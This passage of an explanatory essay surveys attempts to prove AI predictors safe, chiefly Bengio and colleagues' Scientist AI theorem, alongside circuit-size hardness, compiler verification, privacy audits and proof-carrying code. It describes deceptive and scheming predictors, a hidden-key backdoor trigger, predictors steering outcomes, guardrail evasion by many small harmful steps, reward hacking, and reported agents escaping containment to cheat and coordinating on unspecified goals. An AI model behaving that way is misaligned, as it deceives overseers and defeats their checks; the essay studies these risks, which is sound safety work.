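In 2021 Christiano called Hubinger's argument a "reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question. He then asked more narrowly whether selecting for small circuits can itself cause deception, or whether the deception always has another source, such as an unsafe search that the circuit runs internally. If selecting for small circuits is harmless in itself, designers might get a circuit to use the same method whenever it learns.

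He sketches how this might work. Suppose designers have a safe way to search for models, one that penalises computation and performs as well as unsafe ways. They use it to find a model M. To answer a question about the distant future, M runs an unsafe search, finds a model X that did well on some tests, and reports X's forecast. The human who scores M can't check this forecast, so the best evidence for it is that X did well on the tests. But M could have searched safely and found another model that did equally well on them. A human who understands why safe search is better would trust that model over X wherever their forecasts differ. The scores would therefore push M towards searching safely.

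Christiano says it is "totally unclear" whether this could work at every level of learning within learning, but he doesn't think Hubinger's counterexample should scare people away from the approach. The approach requires safe search to use about as few resources as unsafe search, which Taylor gives some reason to doubt. *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system* withdraws some of Taylor's earlier optimism and argues that even the most efficient agents will have daemons and must spend resources controlling them. If an agent's subagents have subagents of their own, this overhead can multiply. Ten levels that each use 10 per cent more resources would raise the total to about 2.6 times what it was. A reply to Taylor's post considers such overhead unlikely to be ruinous in practice, but argues that it rules out proving that a safe agent can be as efficient as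 any other.

### Finding a smallest circuit

Even if somebody proved that no smallest circuit is a daemon, the designer would still have to show that p is a smallest circuit. One smaller circuit that also predicts well would disprove this, but proving it requires ruling out every smaller circuit, and even for 50 gates there are astronomically many candidates.

In the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, a clean version of this task, one is given a complete table of a function's outputs and a number s, and must decide whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the function. *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size* (Allender, Ilango and Vafa, 2021) reports that the problem is hard for SZK, a class that includes some of the problems on which cryptography relies. A fast method for measuring circuit size would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in SZK. When the paper was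 written, nobody knew whether the problem was also NP-hard, as verifying ReLU networks is.

Measuring circuit size has a more direct link to cryptography. Cryptographers build small circuits whose long tables of answers look random, although nearly all truly random tables need large circuits. A fast method for finding the size of the smallest circuit that produces a given table could tell the two kinds apart, so if this kind of cryptography is secure, no such method exists.

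A designer is worse off in one respect, because nobody could write out a complete table of answers for a predictor that reads a page of text. Training usually adjusts the weights of a network whose size the designer has already fixed, and doesn't search for the smallest circuit. Christiano thinks his question matters little in itself, because nearly all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity. He values it for the concepts an answer might produce.

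It may be hard even to show that a circuit is close to the smallest, because the earlier hardness results, as Allender and colleagues note, also apply to fairly rough approximations of circuit size. The theorem might also fail for a circuit that is only close to the smallest. Suppose the smallest circuit for a job has a million gates and the designer's circuit is 1 per cent larger. A saboteur could use some of the extra 10,000 gates to add a trigger that compares part of the question with a secret key of 128 binary digits and forces the answer to 1 if they match. Such a trigger takes at most 256 gates.

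## When almost every member is safe, but not all

A large class of trained networks will usually contain some unsafe members, so a designer may at best be able to prove that almost every member is safe. But in many cases, mathematicians can prove that almost every member of a class has a property without being able to prove that the member they care about has it.

A number is normal if every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as in a random sequence, with each digit appearing a tenth of the time, each pair a hundredth, and so on. In 1909 Émile Borel proved that almost every real number is normal, meaning that a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is normal with probability 1. Drawing a number this way amounts to drawing each digit independently, so by Hoeffding's inequality the share of 7s in the first n digits is very likely to be close to a tenth when n is large.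 Similar arguments cover longer strings.

The number π looks normal in the trillions of digits that computers have calculated, but nobody has proved that it is, or even that it contains infinitely many 7s. Borel's theorem doesn't help, because nobody drew π at random. It is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, and the theorem uses no facts about circles. Someone asked to name a number between 0 and 1 will probably name an exception to the theorem, because no fraction is normal. The digits of 1/7, for example, repeat 142857 forever and never include a 9.

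Circuits give a more extreme example. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost every function that takes n binary digits and outputs one needs roughly 2ⁿ/n gates, which is more than 10²⁸ for n = 100. Researchers would like to prove that some particular problem with quickly checkable solutions, such as 3-SAT, needs very large circuits, but the best lower bound proved so far for any problem of this kind is a little over 3n gates, or about 310 for n = 100. The functions that engineers use, such as adding and sorting, all have small circuits, so it would be wrong to infer from Shannon's result that the function on a particular chip needs an enormous one.

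### How the designer came by the predictor

"Almost every" refers to a probability distribution, and neither π nor the function on a chip was drawn at random from it. To infer the chance that p is dangerous from the dangerous fraction of its class, the designer needs an assumption about how p was picked.

Suppose exactly one of 10¹² predictors is dangerous. A designer who picks one uniformly at random has a 10⁻¹² chance of getting the dangerous one, but a designer who picks the best scorer on some test is certain to get it if it scores best. The enrichment is the factor by which a selection method makes picking a dangerous predictor more likely than it would be with a uniformly random pick. If the enrichment is at most C, the chance of picking a dangerous predictor is at most C times the fraction of the class that is dangerous.

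A count of safe or deceptive predictors is no use without a premise connecting it to what training does, and some arguments for pessimism also lack that premise. The "counting argument" for scheming holds that many more deceptive models than honest ones would do well in training, so training will probably produce a deceptive one. Nora Belrose replies in an online discussion that the argument fails if the indifference principle, which treats the possibilities as equally likely, is invalid.

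Bengio and colleagues try to supply the connection in a June 2026 paper, revised in July. The paper is about the Predictor in "Scientist AI", a design from the Canadian nonprofit LawZero.

### The target and the filter

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. It starts from a prior, which weights every possible causal model of the world, favouring those with short descriptions. Each model's weight is then multiplied by the probability of the data under that model. Suppose two models of a river have equal weights. Under the first, a wet month causes a flood 80 per cent of the time, and under the second, 20 per cent. After one wet month with a flood, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The posterior chance of a flood in the next wet month is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, up from 0.5.

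No computer can do this calculation for every causal model. Training instead reduces a loss J, which measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the posterior's and is zero only if they all agree. Bengio and colleagues treat the posterior as the standard of honesty because its answers depend only on the prior and the data. They also label the data, so a newspaper's statement that a dam is sound enters as "the newspaper said that the dam is sound", and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the dam is sound. The labeling is meant to let the Predictor learn from human text without imitating the people who wrote it.

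The filter, which the paper calls a guardrail, uses the Predictor to estimate the chance of the harmful event H if the system releases an answer and if it doesn't. The filter withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by α or more. With α = 0.1, it would block an answer that raised the chance of H from 1 to 2 per cent (a log-odds increase of 0.7), but allow one that raised it from 1 to 1.05 per cent.

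The filter uses the Predictor's own estimates, so it fails if the Predictor underestimates harm. The definition of a dangerous Predictor therefore uses the posterior's estimates. Its threshold, A_safe, applies to the total rise in log-odds over the whole period of use.

Even a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly could be dangerous by this definition. Suppose 50 answers each raise the log-odds of H by 0.09, and the increases add up. Each answer passes the filter, but together they raise the probability of H from 1 per cent to about 48 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the filtered posterior stays within A_safe, and the designer has to check this assumption for each choice of H.

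### Training without rewards for consequences

The premise about picking concerns the training process, which could favour manipulative Predictors if it rewarded them for what happened after people used their answers. For example, developers might release several versions and keep the one with the fewest errors. This could favour a version that reduced its errors by making its forecasts come true.

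Bengio and colleagues require training to be consequence-invariant, which means that the loss, the rule for updating weights and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on the effects of using a Predictor's answers. The Predictor may still learn to forecast those effects, and training may penalise it if its forecasts differ from the posterior's. Developers may also add later observations to the data for a new training run.

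The formal version is a symmetry condition. If an exchange of future outcomes leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its counterpart under that exchange alike.

An example from the paper shows what such a symmetry excludes. A marker on a line moves one step left or right at a time, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, provided the forecast lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range is correct once published, so a predictor can't choose between them by accuracy. A predictor could steer the marker towards +5 by publishing 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. This means publishing 3/4 at both −3 and +3. A predictor that is unchanged by exchanging left and right can't do this, because if it publishes 3/4 at −3, it must publish 1/4 at +3.

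It could still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the protection depends on the number of suitable symmetries, which they don't analyse.

Bengio and colleagues also don't expect Predictors to satisfy the symmetry during training, since a partly trained network makes asymmetric errors. The requirement applies to the training process and removes any reward for steering, but training may still produce a Predictor that steers. They call the requirement strong and hard to test from a system's behaviour.

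Developers could also break the condition outside the training run, by training ten Predictors and keeping the one that gave the best results in use. The added risk is limited, because the chance that at least one of ten runs produces a dangerous Predictor is at most ten times the chance for a single run.

### The theorem and its proof

Training obviously makes some rare things common, since its purpose is to find predictors with a low loss, and almost no random network has one. Bengio and colleagues therefore compare trained Predictors only with random ones that have a similar loss. They divide the possible values of J into bands of equal width and define two quantities:

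- R_shell is the largest dangerous fraction in any band before training, when the weights are random.
- C_bad is a limit on enrichment. In every band and at every step of training, the dangerous fraction is at most C_bad times what it was in that band before training.

They also assume that training can't produce anything that has zero probability under random initialisation. Theorem 5.26 then states that, at every step,

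chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To prove this, let w_B be the chance that the Predictor is in band B at the step in question, r_B the band's dangerous fraction before training, and s_B its dangerous fraction at that step. The chance of a dangerous Predictor is the sum of w_B × s_B over all bands. By the definition of C_bad, each s_B is at most C_bad × r_B, and by the definition of R_shell, each r_B is at most R_shell. The sum is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell times the sum of the w_B. Since the Predictor is in exactly one band, the w_B add up to 1, so the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell.

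The table gives an invented example with R_shell = 10⁻¹² and C_bad = 10⁶.

| Loss band | Share of predictors before training | Share after training | Dangerous fraction before | Largest dangerous fraction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Almost all | 1% | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Middle | 10⁻²⁰ | 9% | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Low | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 90% | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ |

By the theorem, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million, and adding up the rows gives a slightly lower limit of about 9 × 10⁻⁷. The chance before training was about 10⁻¹⁵, so it may have risen almost a billionfold, even though enrichment within each band is at most a millionfold. The rest of the rise would come from Predictors moving into bands where danger was already more common.

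The proof would work for any property in place of "dangerous", and some value of C_bad always exists when the number of bands is finite. In the table, C_bad = 10¹⁵ is certainly large enough, because it allows every dangerous fraction to rise to 1 or more. But the bound is then 10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹² = 1,000, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once the limit on enrichment is granted. The bound is useful only if R_shell and C_bad are small.

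The bound also describes training runs, and what the designer later learns about p can change the probability that p is dangerous. Suppose a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous Predictor, and p then fails a test that every dangerous Predictor fails, along with one in 10,000 safe ones. The chance that p is dangerous is now about 1 per cent.

### Ten thousand errors with one cause

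To show why R_shell might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues describe a mental-health chatbot whose replies the Predictor checks for risk. Let H be severe harm to a number of users who were healthy at first. Causing it would probably take a long period of gradual influence, with the Predictor wrongly passing the chatbot's replies at, say, 100 critical points with each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is

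0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Suppose that one predictor in 10,000 treats long conversations as a sign of recovery and so passes all the critical replies. The dangerous fraction is then at least 10⁻⁴. Even with no enrichment, the theorem can't guarantee a chance below one in 10,000, and with C_bad = 10⁶ the bound is at least 100. Yet the share of predictors that make any given error has only risen from 1 per cent to about 1.01 per cent, so measuring errors one at a time would hardly reveal the difference.

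Bengio and colleagues define R_shell as the actual fraction of predictors with the whole pattern of errors, so it already reflects any common cause of those errors. The theorem therefore doesn't assume independence, and this objection doesn't refute it. But they call the 1 per cent figure merely illustrative, and 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is not evidence that R_shell is small.

A neural network's errors could plausibly share a cause, because the same weights produce all its answers. That cause can also go unnoticed in training. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defines "saferous" as safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E holds throughout training, examples of safe behaviour fit both concepts equally well. A risk checker that learned "saferous" instead of "safe" could make all its errors once E stops holding.

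A predictor that answers 0.5 to every question is an extreme case of a common cause. If the chatbot's checker uses this predictor and rejects any reply with an estimated risk above 1 per cent, it blocks every reply. But if the checker uses the guardrail's rule, it compares the estimated risk with and without the reply. Both estimates are 0.5, so the difference is zero and the checker passes every reply for any α above zero.

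This matters because many networks start with answers close to 0.5. Bengio and colleagues suggest that such a start could be conservative, since a network makes a dangerous error only when it gives a probability below some small threshold. That reasoning works for a fixed limit on risk, but not for a comparison of two risks. Under the comparison rule, if the chatbot is harmful, most random networks in a high-loss band might count as dangerous. R_shell would then be close to 1, and the bound would be useless even after training had left that band. A second version of the theorem, in the paper's appendix, avoids this by giving each band its own bound, weighted by the chance that training is in that band.

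### The argument from high dimensions

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research programme, Bengio argues that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small volume in the space of predictors. The 2026 paper's appendix gives a geometric argument for a similar claim.

Picture a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each of d possible questions. In the simplest version of the argument, all the arrows in a band have the same length and every direction is equally likely. Suppose m of the questions matter for H. On average, a share m/d of an arrow's squared length lies in those m dimensions. If danger requires a share of at least v, which is larger than m/d, the dangerous fraction is at most

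exp(−(d/2) × D), where D = v ln(v/a) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − a)) and a = m/d.

With a million questions, of which 10,000 matter, the average share is 1 per cent. The dangerous fraction is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ if danger requires a share of 2 per cent, and at most about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ if it requires half.

A common cause weakens this argument too, because it makes many errors point the same way. If the errors come from only 100 independent causes, one of which matters for H, the average share is still 1 per cent. But d is now 100, and the upper limit on the dangerous fraction for a 2 per cent share is 82 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors lie in "flat" directions, where a predictor can change a lot with little effect on its loss.

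The full bound in the appendix multiplies this fraction by three more factors: the number of error patterns that could cause H, how strongly random initialisation favours them, and the enrichment from training. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithms of the first and third factors to grow at most linearly with m. They consider this favourable because m is much smaller than d.

But a large d isn't enough. If m stays at 10,000 and danger again requires twice the average share, raising d from a million to a billion changes the limit on the dangerous fraction only from about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ to about 10⁻⁸³⁹, because the exponent now depends almost entirely on m. An enrichment of eᵐ, which growth in proportion to m would allow, is about 10⁴³⁴³, more than enough to offset either figure. If danger requires half of the total error, however, rarity easily outweighs that enrichment. So the argument depends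 on how concentrated the errors must be, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet formally shown that R_shell is small for specific scenarios.

### What training makes common by accident

Training routinely produces behaviour that is almost impossible at initialisation. A network that answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random has a chance of about 10⁻³⁰¹ of getting them all right, but after training a perfect score may be typical. An enrichment of a million is tiny by comparison, so it may seem unreasonable to assume that C_bad is at most a million.

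Bengio and colleagues can reply that correct answers reduce the loss, so this change moves networks from one band to another and doesn't count towards C_bad. Enrichment within a band would require training to favour dangerous Predictors over others with the same loss. Training has no direct signal for this, because it never uses the consequences of answers. Any remaining enrichment must come from accidental correlations between danger and something that does affect training, such as gradients or the curvature of the loss.

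That is a good answer for behaviour that training rewards, but training can also have strong side effects. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, reversing the noise in the training examples makes the trained classifier get every one of them wrong, although nothing in training rewards these errors. A classifier whose noise weights had the same overall size but a random direction would be about as accurate on new inputs, and would get nearly all the altered examples right. So training can make a coordinated pattern of errors nearly certain even when that pattern is extremely rare among classifiers of the same accuracy. These errors are harmless because reversed noise never occurs by chance, and a Predictor would be dangerous only if the side effect fell on the questions that matter for H. But the example shows that enrichment can be large even for behaviour that training doesn't reward.

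Recent incidents with AI agents are weaker evidence. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. However, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), today's most powerful systems learn by imitating people and then through rewards for answers that users approve. The Scientist AI design excludes both. So the incidents support LawZero's concern about ordinary training, but they don't show how much enrichment would occur without that training.

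The appendix proposes a more direct test, which is to compare Predictors with the same loss and check whether gradients, curvature or other quantities available during training can identify the ones that behave badly. If they can, enrichment could be large. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a model using measurements from training predicted later reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted) with an AUC of 0.82. Signs of future bad behaviour can therefore be visible in training, but this result doesn't concern Scientist AI, and an AUC doesn't determine the enrichment factor.

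Comparing predictors within bands also can't help if danger is more common among good predictors. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the best predictor of the data is likely to be a consequentialist (a system that chooses its outputs for their results), because such systems are more general than collections of simple rules. One commenter objects that the post's examples put an advanced agent in a box and ask it to match reality, whereas designers usually fit a model to past observations and extrapolate.

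Bengio and colleagues assume that the filtered posterior is safe, so in their framework the worry can't apply at a loss of exactly zero, where the Predictor agrees with the posterior. But the dangerous fraction could still be high at the low, positive losses that real training reaches.

### When the posterior itself is wrong

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so a mistake in the posterior also affects the definition of safety. If the posterior leaves out a way that answers lead to H, a Predictor that also leaves it out counts as safe. The paper assumes that the prior and data collection are neutral, and does not cover deliberate manipulation of either.

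A prior that favours short descriptions could cause trouble even if nobody tampers with it. Solomonoff induction has a similar prior, and Mark Xu argued that the inhabitants of a simulated universe could take control of its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If an explanation involving such agents came to dominate the posterior, they expect it would show up when people asked the Predictor to explain the data. They also expect a posterior that models a malicious agent to assign a high probability to the harm the agent would do, which would make the filter withhold more answers.

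This reply works well for a malicious agent in our own world, such as a saboteur at a power station. It is less convincing for Xu's agents, who act on our world only through the forecasts. They would also control their program's forecast of H and could make it low. In that case, a Predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still mislead the filter.

### Evidence for the two numbers

Bengio and colleagues concede that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. They propose instead to look for dangerous Predictors in narrow loss bands, especially the bands where training ends up. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it, because a search, like repeated training runs, can easily miss one predictor in 10¹².

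Measuring the dangerous fraction before training is especially hard in the bands that matter most. In the table above, only one random network in 10⁴⁰ falls in the low-loss band, so nobody could collect a sample by initialising networks at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics that can sample rare energy levels. For a large network, such a method would have to sample all parts of the band fairly, and it could miss a small dangerous region for the same reason any other search could.

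Lowering A_safe doesn't avoid the problem. A Predictor that passes the stricter threshold is safer, but more Predictors count as dangerous, so R_shell may rise.

For readers who doubt the limit on enrichment, the paper offers a simpler result that needs no bound on C_bad. As training continues and the Predictor approaches the posterior, its risk approaches that of the filtered posterior, which the paper assumes is acceptable. But this guarantees nothing at any particular step, and developers have to stop training at some point. The paper's convergence assumption also allows large errors on a set of questions that becomes rare but needn't disappear. If a disaster depends on a few unusual questions, the Predictor may still get those wrong.

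LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. Bengio sounded more confident in an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, before the paper came out. He spoke of mathematical conditions sufficient for a "vanishingly small probability" of harm from the AI's own goals. The interview's introduction mentions unnamed critics who doubt that the approach would be so technically solid in practice.

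A reader of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, the 2025 paper behind the wider design, objects that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and predictors, because a system that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as somebody treats its outputs as moves. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't, and want any such agency to be in separate code that people can audit.

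*AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable. It calls Scientist AI an important model-level approach and recommends supplementing the Predictor's assessments with controls that are at least partly independent of it. Such controls would help with a common cause of error if they don't share it. A second checker trained on the same data might also mistake long conversations for a sign of recovery, whereas a clinician who reads a sample of them might not.

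## Showing that the predictor in hand belongs to the class

A theorem about a class is no use to a designer who can't show that p is a member. For the clip, this takes a glance at the last step of the program. For the smallest circuit that does a job, it may be practically impossible. In between, designers have three options:

- They can build p in a way that makes it a member, as with the clip.
- They can trust the process that made p, such as a compiler or a training run, to produce only members.
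- They can ignore where p came from and check the finished p.

All three leave the designer with something to trust, but not the same thing.

### Building membership in

A designer who adds a clip has to trust that the running program applies it to every answer as the last step. Larger systems need more trust of this kind. For example, programmers sometimes want to add code to the kernel, the core of an operating system, where a faulty program can crash the whole machine. Linux's established mechanism for this, eBPF, inspects each extension before running it. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (2025) describes an alternative that skips this inspection. Programmers write extensions in the safe part of the language Rust, whose rules exclude many memory errors, and the extensions can reach the kernel only through a library of safe functions. A small run-time system handles properties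 that are hard to establish in advance, such as whether the extension finishes.

The kernel's owner then has to trust the Rust compiler, the library and the run-time system. These are the same for every extension, so they are worth examining carefully. But the owner also has to know that a given piece of machine code came from that compiler, which is a fact about the code's history.

### Trusting the process

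A digital signature can show where code came from. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula calls this a weak basis for safety, because even trusted people and their compilers sometimes make mistakes, and the people could also act maliciously.

The argument is stronger if somebody has proved that the process produces only members of the class. Suppose a designer has proved that a predictor's C source code never returns a number above 0.9. The computer runs machine code that a compiler produced from that source code, and a compiler bug could mean that the proof doesn't hold for the machine code. CompCert is a C compiler with computer-checked proofs that its main stages preserve the meaning of every program they translate. If the designer uses CompCert, nobody has to inspect the machine code for errors from those stages.

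The alternative is to validate each compilation separately. An unproved compiler translates the program, and a second program, the validator, compares the result with the source. If somebody has proved that the validator never accepts a wrong translation, an accepted translation is as trustworthy as one from a proven compiler. Developers can also change the compiler without writing a new proof. But the validator has to run every time, and it may reject a correct translation that it can't verify.

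Validation works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage, so a compiler has to decide which variables will share one. A good arrangement is difficult to find, but checking it only requires confirming that no two variables share a register while the program still needs both of their values. CompCert itself uses validation here, with an unproved program that proposes the arrangement and a proven one that checks it.

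### Bugs in a proven compiler

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers on random programs from their generator, Csmith. The C standard lists 191 kinds of behaviour that make a program meaningless and 52 that leave the compiler a choice. Csmith avoids programs whose results depend on any of these, so each program should print the same output with every correct compiler for the same kind of machine. If the versions from three compilers print 7, 7 and 9, the third compiler is probably wrong.

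Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The total included 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. GCC's developers considered 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to delay a release.

CompCert's proof didn't cover its front end, the part that reads the source code, and six of the bugs in CompCert were there. One affected a function that tests whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that is either 0 or 1. The function should always return true, but the compiled version returned false because CompCert had treated the numbers as unsigned.

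Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One kind of instruction stores a certain number in 16 bits, so the number can't be below −32,768. The description omitted this limit, and CompCert generated an instruction containing −44,432. The proof was correct for the processor as described, which differed from the real one. The assembler, which turns the instructions into binary code, caught this error.

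Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes. But in about six years of processor time, they found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, where all the other compilers had bugs. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong translations. This is good evidence for the value of proving things about a process. It also suggests looking for the remaining faults in the unproved parts and in the assumptions about the machine. CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the proof to more of the front end.

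### A guarantee that the trained model doesn't show

A machine-code program can at least be compared with its source. Some guarantees about training leave nothing in the finished model to check. Differential privacy, which protects the people whose records a model was trained on, is one of them. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets A and B that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

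P(model in S, given A) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, given B) + δ.

With ε = 0.21 and a negligible δ, including somebody's record can make an outcome at most 1.23 times as probable.

This definition concerns all the models that the procedure might have produced, and a designer has only one of them. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the predictor 0.3 + 0.4x is perfectly private. Another procedure might return 0.3 + 0.4x if Alice's record is in the data and 0.2 + 0.5x if it isn't, so its output reveals whether she took part. If both return 0.3 + 0.4x, a designer can't tell from the formula which procedure produced it. Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariance, which is also a condition on the training process, so inspecting the finished Predictor can't confirm it.

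The designer must therefore trust both the proof about the procedure and the program that carries it out. The standard private method calculates how each training example would change the weights, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to hide any single example's effect. The proof requires the amount of noise to match the largest effect one example can have.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited an open-source program for a variant of this method called Backpropagation Clipping. Its developers claimed that it could train a network to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9 per cent accuracy, with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The audit had three steps:

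1. The auditors took a standard set of 60,000 images and made a second set by adding one image with a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in the corner.
2. They trained 100,000 models on each set.
3. They guessed that a model had seen the extra image if its loss on that image was below 2.64, a threshold they had chosen using other models.

Tramèr and colleagues guessed that a model had seen the image for 4,922 of the models that had and 174 of those that hadn't. If the claim were true, a guess that was wrong for 174 models in 100,000 could be right for only about 216 in 100,000. After allowing for chance, they concluded with near certainty that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. An ε that large means the extra image made some outcomes at least 16 times as probable.

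The error was in the program, which trained on batches of 4,096 examples and used their average loss, so it had already divided each example's effect by 4,096 before limiting its size. It divided by 4,096 again when calculating the noise, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar mistakes in other private training programs. Adding the correct amount of noise makes the model significantly less accurate, so part of the method's apparent advantage came from the bug.

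An audit like this can refute a privacy claim but can't establish one, because even if the guess had failed for this image, it might have worked for another. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that a proof gives an upper limit on ε and an audit gives a lower limit. It studies audits that use less compute by training only one model, then guessing which of many known examples were in its training data. For some algorithms, the lower limit from such an audit seems to stay below the true value even with unlimited data. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) says that modern private programs chain together many components, which makes them hard to audit from inputs and outputs alone. It proposes a method that also uses some knowledge of their internal steps.

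### Programs that carry their own proof

Checking the finished product removes the need to trust how it was made. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced proof-carrying code, a way to do this for untrusted code in a kernel. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, and anyone who submits a program must include a formal proof that the program obeys it. The kernel checks the proof once and can then run the program at full speed.

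In one of their examples, a kernel keeps a table in which each user has an entry made up of a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both, but may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero. Suppose a program reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise changes the data word. The kernel works through the instructions and derives the statement that has to be true for the program to be safe:

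The program may read the tag and, if the tag isn't zero, may change the data word.

This follows immediately from the policy, so the proof is very short. If somebody removes the test for zero, the kernel instead derives the statement that the program may change the data word whatever the tag is. The old proof doesn't prove this, so the kernel rejects the program. A tampered program that still passes the check is also safe.

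Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, which are small programs that select network messages for an application. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Generating one took about 5 to 10 seconds, according to Lee (1996), and sometimes a programmer had to supply a fact about arithmetic. As Necula notes, the kernel's owner has to trust only the soundness of the policy and the simple program that checks the proof, not the programmer or the software that found the proof. But the policy relies on a description of the processor, and the bugs in CompCert show that such a description can be wrong.

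The same idea works for predictors. Let K be a program, called the checker, that receives a predictor f and some accompanying data c, called a certificate, and then accepts or rejects f. The theorem to prove is:

For every f and every c, if K accepts f with c, then f is safe.

Somebody has to prove this only once. For each new predictor p, the designer then obtains a certificate and runs K. In the three-line argument, C is the class of predictors that K would accept with some certificate, so if K accepts, p belongs to C and is safe.

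This combines universal and instance-level proof. The certificate can use any fact about p, including the value of every weight, while the theorem guarantees that K accepts only sound certificates. An untrusted AI system could therefore write the certificate, since a wrong one can't make K accept a dangerous predictor. But K may reject a safe predictor because nobody has found the right certificate for it. The hardness results for neural networks suggest that some safe networks may have no certificate of practical length.

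The checker can also contain bugs, so K should be as small and simple as possible. In *Testing static analyzers with randomly generated programs*, Cuoq, Monate and colleagues used Csmith to test Frama-C, a collection of tools that analyse C programs. They found fifty bugs in Frama-C and several in Csmith. Neural network verifiers are large programs that also have bugs. If they had to produce certificates for a small checker, a bug in the verifier could cause a safe network to be rejected but couldn't get a dangerous one accepted.

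### A car that can always stop in time

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer combine a theorem about a class with a check of one network. Their method, VerSAILLE, closely fits the three-line argument, although it is for controllers, which choose actions instead of making forecasts.

The main example is a car approaching another car from behind, where the car in front drives at a constant speed. Suppose the gap between them is shrinking by 20 metres per second, and the car behind can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of s, the braking distance is s²/(2 × 5), so here it is 40 metres. The controller chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. It may always brake fully, but it may choose something else only if the gap 0.1 seconds later will still be longer than the braking distance. The table applies this rule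 to two actions: keeping the same speed and accelerating at 5 metres per second squared.

| Gap now | Keep the same speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | Allowed: 43.0 m left, 40.0 m needed | Allowed: 42.98 m left, 42.03 m needed |
| 44 m | Allowed: 42.0 m left, 40.0 m needed | Forbidden: 41.98 m left, 42.03 m needed |
| 41 m | Forbidden: 39.0 m left, 40.0 m needed | Forbidden: 38.98 m left, 42.03 m needed |

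Full braking is always safe because it reduces the gap and the braking distance by the same amount. If the gap starts at 41 metres, 0.1 seconds of full braking leaves a gap of 39.025 metres and a closing speed of 19.5 metres per second. Braking from that speed requires 38.025 metres, so the car still has 1 metre to spare.

If the gap between the cars is longer than the braking distance at one decision, it will still be longer than the braking distance at the next, whichever allowed action the controller chooses. By induction, the cars never collide. The set of allowed actions is called a control envelope, and the theorem covers every controller that stays inside it. Teuber and colleagues use envelopes with computer-checked proofs, which involve the motion of the cars but no network weights.

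To show that a particular network belongs to this class, a verifier has to establish that the network never chooses a forbidden action when the gap is longer than the braking distance. The verifier only has to consider a single decision, because the theorem already covers everything afterwards. Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier finds no forbidden decision, the network has the envelope's guarantee for unlimited time.

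The braking distance depends on s², while most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate the curve with straight lines and give the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. When the verifier reports a counterexample, their tool checks whether it also violates the exact condition.

### What the checks found

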